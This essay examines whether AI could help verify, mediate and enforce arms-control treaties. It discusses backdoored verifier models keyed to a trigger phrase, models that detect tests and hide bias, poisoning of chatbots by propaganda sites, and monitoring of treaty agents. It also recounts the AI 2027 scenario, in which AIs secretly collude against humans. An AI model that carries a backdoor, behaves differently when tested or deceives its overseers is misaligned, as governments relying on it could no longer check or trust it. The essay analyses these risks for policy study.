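Dismantling a chip would not reveal a flaw in the model. As with satellite software, whoever trains the model could plant a backdoor, so that it gives accurate answers until a certain phrase appears in A's logs and then answers "consistent" whatever the logs show. If the phrase is five words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. Checking a hash of the model's weights would confirm that the agreed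 model was running, but that model could contain the backdoor.

Running the same model on two machines would solve part of the problem. A and B could each bring a machine, load both with A's records in a sealed room, and accept the answer only if the two results match. This would catch a machine that one side had altered. Unaltered machines could also give different answers, because chips can round numbers differently and one may put a borderline case over the threshold. Engineers would therefore have to fix the order of every calculation. The comparison would still miss a backdoor in the model itself, since both copies would contain it.

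Two different models, one from each side, probably would not make the same mistakes. If each is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong together in only 0.04 per cent. They disagree in about 4 per cent, and human officials could settle those cases. But either government could train its model to disagree whenever a verdict was inconvenient.

Both sides might want to read the model's weights before accepting it, and Shumailov and colleagues consider openly available models the practical choice for a machine that everyone can check. But A writes the records that the model will read, and with its own copy A could spend months looking for wording that makes the model overlook missing launchers. Keeping the weights from A would prevent this. A sealed machine that can give only one of a few answers would protect most of A's secrets even if A never saw the weights.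 A would still need some assurance that B's secret model would not accuse it falsely.

### What tests of a model can show

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that inspectors have no physical measurement for AI like the neutron readings that told two Soviet missiles apart. The nearest equivalent would be interpretability research, which tries to identify what the parts of a neural network do. According to the paper, this research cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive. A government accused on such evidence could easily find a reputable expert to dispute it.

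The contrast is fair for a question such as whether a model will ever favour one side, but less fair for the go-between's narrow task. Inspectors can measure how often a model finds missing launchers in a thousand sets of test records, and rival experts can repeat the measurement. It is harder to show that the model will do as well on real records.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the danger of a model behaving differently in tests to malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that advanced models often suspect they are in a test. A model that suspects a test may still behave as usual, but a good result gives less assurance about how it will behave in use.

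Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model secretly favours A, and that a biased model would show its bias in one test out of five. After 100 tests with no sign of bias, B could be almost certain that the model was fair. But if a biased model could detect 95 of the tests and hide its bias in them, it would pass the other five about a third of the time, so 100 clean results would lower B's estimate only from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent. If it could detect every test, B's estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

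The go-between has some protection against this. It has no memory and sees only records in a fixed format, so it has fewer clues that it is being tested than an AI agent that can look around a computer. Testers could also slip old records with known violations into its ordinary work, much as inspectors assign detectors at random. A treaty-following AI that acts in the world for its government would be much harder to test convincingly, because testers would have to fake far more of its surroundings. Neither precaution would expose a backdoor, because a backdoored model misbehaves when it sees its trigger, whether or not it can tell that it is being tested.

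### How much confidence is enough?

States have never had certainty in verification, so these doubts need not be fatal. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) offer lessons from nuclear arms control to people working on AI verification. They advise against planning for the worst case and, like Wan and colleagues, think the main obstacles to strong verification have been political.

For a government that weighs gains against losses, cheating stops being worthwhile well before detection is certain. If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from success, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. At the neutron test's 81 per cent, cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain were more than four times the loss. Even a mediocre go-between could therefore be useful, especially alongside satellites and human inspectors.

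This reasoning is more reassuring when inspections fail independently than when they all rely on the same software. If a cheat has a 19 per cent chance of escaping each of five independent inspections, its chance of escaping all five is about 0.02 per cent. But if all five use the same model, and there is a 19 per cent chance that the model contains a backdoor, the cheat could escape every inspection through that one flaw, and further inspections with the same model would not help. Using several unrelated methods is therefore more valuable than perfecting one.

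Deterrence also does less to protect secrets. A government that catches its rival cheating can respond by rebuilding its own forces. If it instead discovers that the go-between has been leaking the positions of its mobile launchers, it can leave the treaty, but its rival already has the information and may be able to use it before the launchers move.

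## Can AI mediate disputes and divide contested resources?

States often arm because they contest something specific, such as an island chain, a river or a border province, and settling the dispute removes one reason to keep the weapons. In Richardson's equations, such a dispute adds to each country's grievance. Suppose two countries would level off at 20 units of arms each. If a settlement halved both their grievances, they would level off at 10 instead. If they made a one-off cut to 10 without reducing the grievances, they would build back up to 20.

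AI could help rivals divide what they are fighting over, find wording they both accept, or see that a war would go worse than they hope. Some evidence supports each of these uses, but very little of it comes from hostile governments.

### Dividing three zones

The best-known procedure for dividing several items between two parties, Adjusted Winner, needs no AI. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor described it in the 1990s, and New York University's *Adjusted Winner* explains the steps. Each party secretly divides 100 points among the items according to how much it wants them. Each item first goes to the party that put more points on it. The party with the higher total then hands over items, starting with the one for which the ratio of its points to the other party's is smallest, until both have the same total.

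Suppose countries A and B both claim three zones of sea.

| | A's points | B's points | Goes first to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | 50 | 30 | A |
| Zone 2 | 30 | 40 | B |
| Zone 3 | 20 | 30 | B |

A starts with 50 points and B with 70, so B has to give something up. Zone 2 costs B 40/30 = 1.33 points for each point A gains, and zone 3 costs it 1.5, so B gives up part of zone 2. If p is the part that A receives, the totals are equal when

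50 + 30p = 70 − 40p

This gives p = 2/7. A gets zone 1 and two-sevenths of zone 2, and B gets everything else. Each side's share is worth about 58.6 points by its own valuation. Neither would want to swap, because each values the other's share at about 41.4.

Cutting every zone in half would have given each side 50 points. The extra 8.6 points come entirely from the two sides valuing the zones differently. If A and B had allocated their points identically, the procedure would also have given each side 50.

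Denoon and Brams applied the method in 1997 to the Spratly Islands, more than 230 islets and reefs in the South China Sea. China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei all claim some or all of them, partly because of the oil and gas that may lie nearby. They split the area into five zones and divided these between China and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose members would then divide their share among themselves. They tested three ways China might assign its points and two ways ASEAN might. The six resulting divisions gave each side between 65 and 83 per cent of its assumed points.

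These percentages depend on Denoon and Brams's guesses about each side's priorities. They show how much China and ASEAN could gain from a deal if they care most about different zones. If both care most about the same zone, each would get little more than half.

### False points, indivisible stakes and future power

A country that knows what its rival wants can gain by lying. Suppose A knows that B will put 30, 40 and 30 points on the three zones. A declares 31, 40 and 29, which is just enough to win zone 1. A then seems to gain little from that zone, so the procedure compensates it with nearly half of zone 2. B could exploit an honest A in the same way by declaring 49, 30 and 21.

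| | What A really gets | What B really gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Only A lies | 64.6 | 50.5 |
| Only B lies | 50.5 | 69.3 |
| Both lie | 41.4 | 41.4 |

If both lie, zone 1 goes to B and most of the rest goes to A, the reverse of what they wanted. An honest side always gets at least half of the total value by its own valuation, so lying helps only when the other side is honest.

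According to New York University, this is a minor problem in practice because a liar needs very precise information. If B actually put 32 points on zone 1, A would lose the zone with a bid of 31 and end up with about 37 points. But governments study their rivals for decades, and software could make their estimates more precise, as it could under Salter's rule.

The procedure splits at most one item, but nobody knows beforehand which one, so every item has to be divisible. A mediator can help by getting both sides to agree on a larger and a smaller part of the disputed item before either knows which part it will receive. Two countries could also share the income from a gas field instead of drawing a line through it. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes cause many wars because such arrangements are possible. However, a government that has told its public for years that an island is sacred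 may find it hard to accept 71 per cent of it.

The points for separate items also have to add up to the value of having those items together. If zone 2 contains an airfield and zone 3 the only fuel depot nearby, the two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. The sides would have to treat them as one item, which leaves fewer items to trade.

The most serious objection for arms control is that a share of territory can change who would win the next war. *Apportionment and Sequential Allocation* (Smith 2013), a student paper on the Spratlys, attributes the lack of cooperation there to relative gains, meaning that each claimant cares about its rivals' shares as well as its own. Suppose zone 1 has a deep harbour, and a naval base there would later give A an even chance of seizing everything B holds. B's 58.6 points are then worth only 29.3. If fighting now would give B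 an even chance of winning all three zones but lose it 10 points whatever the outcome, war is worth 40 points to B, so B would rather fight than accept a division that looks fair on paper.

B could put more points on zone 1 to keep A out, but the danger of the harbour depends on who holds the other zones, so its value can't simply be added to theirs. A's promise not to build a base would help if B could verify it and trusted A to keep it. Sharing a river also requires trust. A treaty can easily assign a volume of water to each side, but the upstream country controls the dam and could withhold the other side's share.

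Before using Adjusted Winner, the sides have to agree on what the issues are and what it would mean to win each one. New York University expects hard bargaining at this stage, which a mediator normally handles. AI might help with this, but it adds nothing to the arithmetic that follows, which takes a few minutes by hand.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it with 5,734 people in Britain, who worked mostly in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the program counted these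 predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. The group members then privately criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and were offered a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other group members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional diplomats.

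The sessions also moved groups towards a common position. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about 8 percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge. In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinions shifted on five of nine questions, but not on Brexit.

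The machine used a very old language model, Chinchilla, and a current model would surely write better drafts, but better drafting would not solve the problem of having only two parties. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute most of the machine's success to the simulated election. With two voters, if A prefers one draft treaty and B prefers another, the vote is tied, so the election can only eliminate drafts that both sides like less than some alternative.

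The machine could instead estimate how strongly each side feels and choose the draft that is best for the less satisfied side. Tessler and colleagues warn that comparing strength of feeling may reward participants who exaggerate. A government would have strong reason to exaggerate, as it would when assigning points in Adjusted Winner. The British volunteers had little reason to, because approving a paragraph about the voting age did not commit them to anything.

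An AI-drafted treaty might also be harder to defend at home. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes an "AI penalty" in public attitudes to deliberation that uses AI.

### AI advice in actual conflicts

Mediators already use AI, mostly to gather information. According to the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* (2025), more than 6,500 Sudanese took part in a political process through online platforms that used AI, and the company Hala Systems has applied AI to satellite images to help monitor ceasefires in Yemen and Ukraine.

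AI has also served as an adviser to one side in the negotiations over Ukraine. The Living Library's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*, a repost of a 2025 Economist article, describes Strategic Headwinds, a project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington that aims to help Western diplomats. In November 2026 Vladimir Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev told a conference in Moscow that he uses AI to analyse draft peace terms. He gave the example of asking how to make an agreement reflect Russia's position more fully, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. He did not name the models.

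Dmitriev's question is a normal one for a negotiator, but a mediator would ask what happens when both sides are well advised. Each side would understand its own priorities better, so they might find more trades that suit them both. Each might also find more arguments for holding out.

*AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, who worried mainly about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. It concludes that AI should support human mediators instead of replacing their judgement, and recommends starting with a small trial of a tool for simulating scenarios.

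AI systems' advice on resolving conflicts has scored poorly in tests by one specialist body, the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT). In June 2025 IFIT put three situations from Mexico, Sudan and Syria to six AI systems, and two teams of five researchers scored each answer on ten aspects of good practice. The average was 26.7 out of 100. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) concludes that the systems gave dangerous advice without the basic checks that any human mediator would make. When IFIT repeated the test with the same situations a year later, the average rose to 37.1 (*AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing*, 2026). ChatGPT scored highest, with 47, which was below the pass mark of 50.

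These scores may understate what the models can do. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) reports that, within weeks of the first test, a short set of extra instructions was found to reduce the main weaknesses. A foreign ministry using the models would presumably write such instructions. Three situations are also a small sample, and a score of 37 out of 100 is hard to interpret without knowing what an experienced mediator would score on the same questions.

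### Could a shared forecast prevent a war?

A forecast trusted by both sides could reduce private information, one of Fearon's causes of war. In the $100 dispute, where fighting costs each side $20, suppose each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects $60 from a war, and no division can give both that much. Suppose a program they trust then puts each side's chance at 50 per cent. If each lowers its own estimate only partway, to 70 per cent, it expects $50 from fighting, and an even split is just enough to keep the peace.

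AI forecasters are now good enough to make this idea worth considering. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats as a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from its own tests in July 2026.

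Some of this skill may come from information that nobody would have about a war. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, which is already a good forecast, but a market price wouldn't reveal whether a country's secret missile works. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it.

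A forecast based on public information would therefore leave out much of what matters, and both governments would know this. A government with a secret advantage, as Japan had in 1904, would be right to ignore a forecast that omitted that advantage.

The two sides could give their secrets to a sealed model that displayed only each side's odds of winning, but the odds can themselves reveal a secret. If A adds its classified files and its chance of winning jumps from 50 to 65 per cent, B learns that A has something important and can start looking for it. Each side could also leave out its weaknesses or add invented strengths, as it would when bluffing a human mediator.

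It would be hard to show that such a program was reliable. Forecasters earn a reputation over hundreds of questions, but wars between major powers are rare. A program might correctly name the winner in seven of the last ten comparable wars, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 17 per cent of the time. The program's training data might also include accounts of all ten wars, so only future wars would be a fair test.

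Even a perfect forecast could do harm if neither side can credibly commit to peace. If the program showed both sides that whoever attacks first wins three times in four, they would agree about the odds, and each would have more reason to attack first.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

If officials use language models for advice on war and disarmament, it matters whether the models tend to make crises worse. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in war games. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some started arms races, a few of which ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

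In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues made one of the few comparisons between models and people, using a crisis scenario between the United States and China with no nuclear options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) say only that the models could be more aggressive and that their answers shifted with details of the scenario.

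Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose their actions at the same time. The actions could differ from the announcements and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

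| | Went as far as tactical nuclear use | Went as far as threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents that Payne had added to the game, which randomly replaced some moves with more violent ones.

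The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession at any point in the tournament. The available actions included eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to back down only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in every game. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot be sure that the deadlines caused the change. If they did, the finding matters for disarmament timetables, which are full of deadlines, because a model that gives calm advice midway through a reduction might give worse advice in the week before the final cut.

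Claude's behaviour raises another problem for gradual disarmament. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once the crisis became nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves. Osgood's and Schelling's plans for small steps both depend on a rival being able to predict later behaviour from early good behaviour, and a rival that judged Claude this way would have been badly misled.

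The games do not show that a model would tell a president to use nuclear weapons. They had winners and losers, and some scenarios presented an opportunity as one that might never come again. People also attack more readily in war games than they would in office, and Payne's game had no human players for comparison. The models were playing a leader, and they may behave differently when asked for advice.

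Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing the advice that models give. In August 2026 they published answers from eight American and Chinese models to 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and the share recommending nuclear use was below 2 per cent for every model.

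The length of Payne's games explains some of the gap between that result and the nuclear use in 95 per cent of his games. They lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made some 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from playing to win against an opponent who retaliates.

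The advice was also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once could easily mistake a chance answer for the model's consistent recommendation. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by up to 8 percentage points.

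The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording. They recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might differ too. It would still be awkward for a mediator, because two governments that consulted the same model about the same crisis could receive advice that made one of them much more threatening.

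Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Governments have mostly promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence which options reach the person deciding.

In twenty-five of the scenarios, the models had to recommend whether a country should cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM and Gemini refused in about 70 per cent of their answers, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in somewhat more than half of theirs. A model's restraint in a crisis does not reliably predict its advice on a treaty, since Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate more often than five of the other seven.

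Some of these refusals may have occurred because the question allowed only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" as answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the arms control questions and allowed other answers, the models gave one in 14 of 24 cases, each time offering to cooperate if certain conditions were met. Real negotiators do the same, since treaties consist largely of conditions. A useful test would let an AI adviser write the terms and then check whether a rival's adviser would accept them.

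## Could AI make promises between rival states binding?

No higher authority can force the United States, Russia or China to keep a treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. The United States then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Russia and China have the same veto power.

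Great powers therefore keep treaties mostly because they expect to lose more by breaking them, for example if the other side rearms in response. The commitment problem remains, because a rival that doubts this incentive will last may refuse to sign.

AI might help rival states make binding promises. A president can't prove to a rival what the next president will do. But if software ran a country's missile factories, the rival could in principle inspect the software and learn how the factories would respond to future orders.

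### Programs that can read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed an idealised version of this in 2004. It starts from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which countries A and B play once. Each decides in secret whether to cut its missiles or build more. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cuts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

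Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by building than by cutting. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cut. Promising to cut changes nothing, because neither side has a reason to keep the promise.

Each government could instead submit a program to make the decision. Each program receives the full text of the other and then chooses whether to cut or build. A's program chooses to cut if the other program's text is identical to its own, and to build otherwise.

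If B submits the same text as A, both programs cut and each side gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program builds and B gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program, a situation Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The two sides cooperate in a single round, without a court or a later round in which to punish cheating.

This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always build are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support roughly any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone, which is 1 here. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, so the governments still have to choose which deal their programs will enforce. For example, A might always cut while B cuts only two times in three, which gives A an average of 2 and B an average of 3.3.

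Matching the text exactly is also fragile. If A's engineers write "cut" and B's write "reduce", both programs build. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't depend on the wording. It cuts unconditionally with a small probability, say one in ten. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. The random chance stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, and together they always cut. A rival that always builds would exploit the program a tenth of the time and average 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, less than the 3 it would get by cutting.

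Real states don't meet the conditions that make this work in the game. There, the program that A reveals is the one that acts, but a real government could show its rival one program and run another, or replace the agreed one overnight. The program in the game also controls everything its side does, whereas a government has engineers, soldiers and other computers that can act outside the program. Each program in the game can read the other's full text, while a real one would have to judge from satellite images whether the rival had cut its forces. And the "text" of a modern AI model is billions of numbers, so reading it doesn't show how the model will handle a new order.

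### An agent that refuses forbidden orders

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a looser version of the idea. Two or more states choose a treaty, and each deploys AI agents that carry out its instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. The treaty's text limits what the agents will do, even if they don't respect the law or fear punishment. AI companies already train models to follow a written set of principles in much the same way.

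A treaty might let states A and B each produce 100 missiles a year. In A's factories, AI agents order the parts, schedule the assembly line and test the finished missiles. In November, with 96 missiles complete, A's defence ministry orders ten more. The agents build four and refuse to build the other six.

An agent that was merely loyal to A might build all ten if it thought B wouldn't notice. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such agents "henchmen" and argues that they would undermine treaties even if A's leaders never ordered a violation. B couldn't tell whether the agents had acted on orders, and would probably assume they had.

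In most doubtful cases, the answer would be less obvious. If the ministry asked for 30 spare rocket motors, for example, the agent would find the relevant provision and check whether an unassembled motor counts as a missile. If the text was unclear, it would consult other legal rules or past rulings. It would then estimate the chance that the order was a breach and compare this with the legal risk the treaty allows. If the estimate was 30 per cent and the treaty allowed 10, the agent would refuse the order and perhaps suggest a smaller one.

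The risk limit would have to cover a year's orders together. If it applied to each order separately, the ministry could place 50 doubtful orders, each with an independent 9 per cent risk of breach. The agents would approve every one, and the chance of at least one breach would be 99 per cent.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, considers how the parties have since applied it, and may consult the negotiating records if the meaning is still unclear. Thirty motors ready for assembly look like a violation if the cap is meant to stop either side from suddenly enlarging its arsenal, but they may not if it is meant to save money. The drafters would therefore need to state the purpose clearly. They could also write a much longer treaty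 than usual, with rules for each factory and part, because the agents could check all of it. But diplomats would have to negotiate every rule, and more rules create more chances for contradictions.

Government lawyers usually prefer whichever defensible reading suits their government, which would probably want its agents to do the same. If A's agents allowed the spare motors and B's did not, A would get ahead without any agent disobeying its instructions. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests a tribunal of human experts whose rulings would guide the agents on both sides. It could rule on hypothetical orders, so both governments would know the answer before anyone wanted the motors.

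Agents that consult outside evidence could also be manipulated. In 2025 researchers found that a network of pro-Russian websites was producing as many as 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A state could plant false accounts of how others had applied the missile cap. The agents should therefore rely only on records that both governments have signed.

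Legal skill is unlikely to be the lasting obstacle. In a leading international student competition in 2025, judges gave average to superior marks to legal arguments that they didn't know AI had written. It is harder to know why an agent reached its conclusion. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it. If A's agent explains why it approved the motors, B can't assume the explanation is the real reason. The two governments might still accept the agents if they decided enough test cases correctly.

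### Who is responsible, and who checks?

If A's agents build 110 missiles anyway, it may be unclear whether A has broken the treaty. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual rules in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its official bodies, even when they exceed their instructions, and for others who act under its direction or control. But the commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group", so A could argue that no human ordered the extra missiles. An agent skilled in law might find another loophole by concluding that the treaty binds states but not software.

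One response would be to make the agents legal persons with duties of their own. *Treaty-Following AI* advises against this because it would separate the agents from the state and blur the state's responsibility. The paper favors treating them as instruments of the state that instructs them, supplies their computing power and can shut them down. The simplest solution would be a treaty clause making each state responsible for whatever its agents do. B could then respond as if one of A's ministers had approved the missiles.

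B would also need to know that the agents in A's factories were the agreed ones and remained so. The proposal lists several possible checks. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the approved model's weights, or measure a data centre's electricity use for signs of computation that doesn't appear in the agent's written reasoning. Every agent could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of the agent's decisions with those of an independent agent.

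As with inspection zones, sampling would catch frequent violations more reliably than rare ones. Updates are another difficulty because the rival would have to approve every new version, and A's armed forces would probably resent waiting for B's permission to install better software.

### Asking someone else to build the missiles

A could avoid these constraints by not using the approved agents. They would refuse to build the 101st missile, but the ministry could give the work to human engineers, another department's software, a private contractor, or a downloaded model that nobody has trained to follow the treaty.

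How much the treaty constrains A therefore depends on how much A needs AI to make missiles. If people working without the agents could make 15 missiles a year, A could secretly add 60 in four years, but if they could make only two a year, it could add just eight. The agents' refusal would matter more as armed forces lost the staff who could do the work without AI.

Making a government rely on people also makes a secret violation more likely to be exposed. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that officials may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution after a change of government. A loyal AI has much less reason to hesitate. If a secret programme needed 500 people, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure within a year would be 92 per cent. With 20 people and a team of unrestricted AI agents, it would be about 10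 per cent.

Other software is therefore a more serious loophole than human labour. The treaty could cover every AI agent in A's territory, but B would then have to look for hidden data centres. *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China could deal with this even if each expects the other to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and put them all in secure data centres that both sides can audit. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim is roughly a decade of slower, more transparent progress. The plan isn't about missiles, but relying on treaty-following agents would require something like it. That is a lot of verification for a missile cap, since inspectors at the factory gate could count most of the missiles produced.

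A could also divide the work among approved agents. If 20 factories each had an agent that knew only about its own factory's order for six missiles, every agent would find its order legal, but A would end up with 120 missiles. To prevent this, the agents would need to share a running total.

Refusing forbidden orders also works better for a cap than for a cut. An agent can decline to build a new missile, but if nobody tells it to dismantle an old one, it has nothing to refuse. To make cuts binding, the agents would need control of the missiles, and the treaty would have to count inaction as a breach. A refusal alone doesn't alert B to the forbidden order. Requiring agents to report such orders to B would deter A more strongly, but A's own software would then be reporting on it to a rival.

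### An enforcer that both sides build

A more ambitious approach is to give the treaty its own AI enforcer. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the same forecasting group, shows how this might go wrong. In one of its two endings, the United States and China spend 2028 building new weapons with the help of superintelligent AIs. In 2029 they agree to stop and to replace both AIs with a single successor that the two AIs design together, Consensus-1, "programmed to desire the success and flourishing of both America and China". International monitors watch America move its chips to the new system, and China follows a similar procedure.

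The deal is a sham because both AIs have secret aims of their own and have already agreed to support each other against the humans. Consensus-1 inherits those aims and kills almost everyone in 2030.

The story identifies a specific weakness in joint design, though it can't show how likely such a disaster is. Joint design is reassuring only if each side's designers really serve that side's interests. The monitors could check which model was running on the chips, but the governments relied on the two AIs to know what its goals would be. In a real project, human experts, or older models that both governments had good reason to trust, would need to examine the design independently.

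In the scenario's other ending, the two governments consider a deal in December 2027 to slow AI development but fail to reach one. The obstacle is mainly political. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes the available technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China would do best to back the world's leading AI laboratory together. They want to end the race for AI, but a joint laboratory would also be a natural place to build an enforcer, since experts from both countries could follow the work from the beginning.

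Such an enforcer might last extremely long. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could sustain institutions that pursue the same goals, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It also suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it, which might solve the commitment problem.

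The argument depends on the institution being able to remember its goals, stay loyal to them and defend itself. Written laws become harder to apply as the world changes, because nobody can ask the people who wrote them about new cases. The institution could instead store an AI that had discussed many hypothetical cases with the institution's founders. Keeping several copies would protect against damage. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, the chance that most of them would be corrupted would be about one in 100,000.

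Human institutions cannot fully rely on their officials' loyalty, because officials want other things and eventually die. Engineers could test the loyalty of AI officials in many simulated crises. When a hard question arose, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original AI, which would have had no time to drift from its goals, or take a vote among many copies. An institution that was already stronger than everyone else could also defend itself by running enough loyal AIs to notice anyone building a weapon that threatened it.

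Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their claims about memory and defence, but less sure about loyalty, which depends on solving the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. They claim that such institutions are feasible, but do not claim that anyone will build one.

The hardest assumption for an arms treaty to meet is that the enforcer has superior strength. The United States, Russia and China would have to give it that strength while they could still refuse. They might do so gradually. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and add more later. This would make the first step easier for governments, but it would also make it easier for them to drift into a permanent arrangement they had never clearly chosen. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set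 in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions among several fairly likely developments that could have extremely persistent effects, though its author is not very confident that they will occur.

### Who could switch it off?

Every answer to this has an obvious drawback.

| Who can switch off the enforcer | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Either government alone | A government that wants to cheat switches it off |
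| Both governments together | If it wrongly disarms A, B may prefer to leave it running |
| A panel with neutral members | Both governments try to influence the neutral members |
| Nobody | A fault or a bad rule continues indefinitely |

Giving each government the right to suspend the enforcer for 30 days once a year might help. If A's factories can make 100 missiles a year, A could build only about eight during the pause, probably too few to matter. But if the enforcer is meant to prevent a surprise attack, even an hour's pause could be too long.

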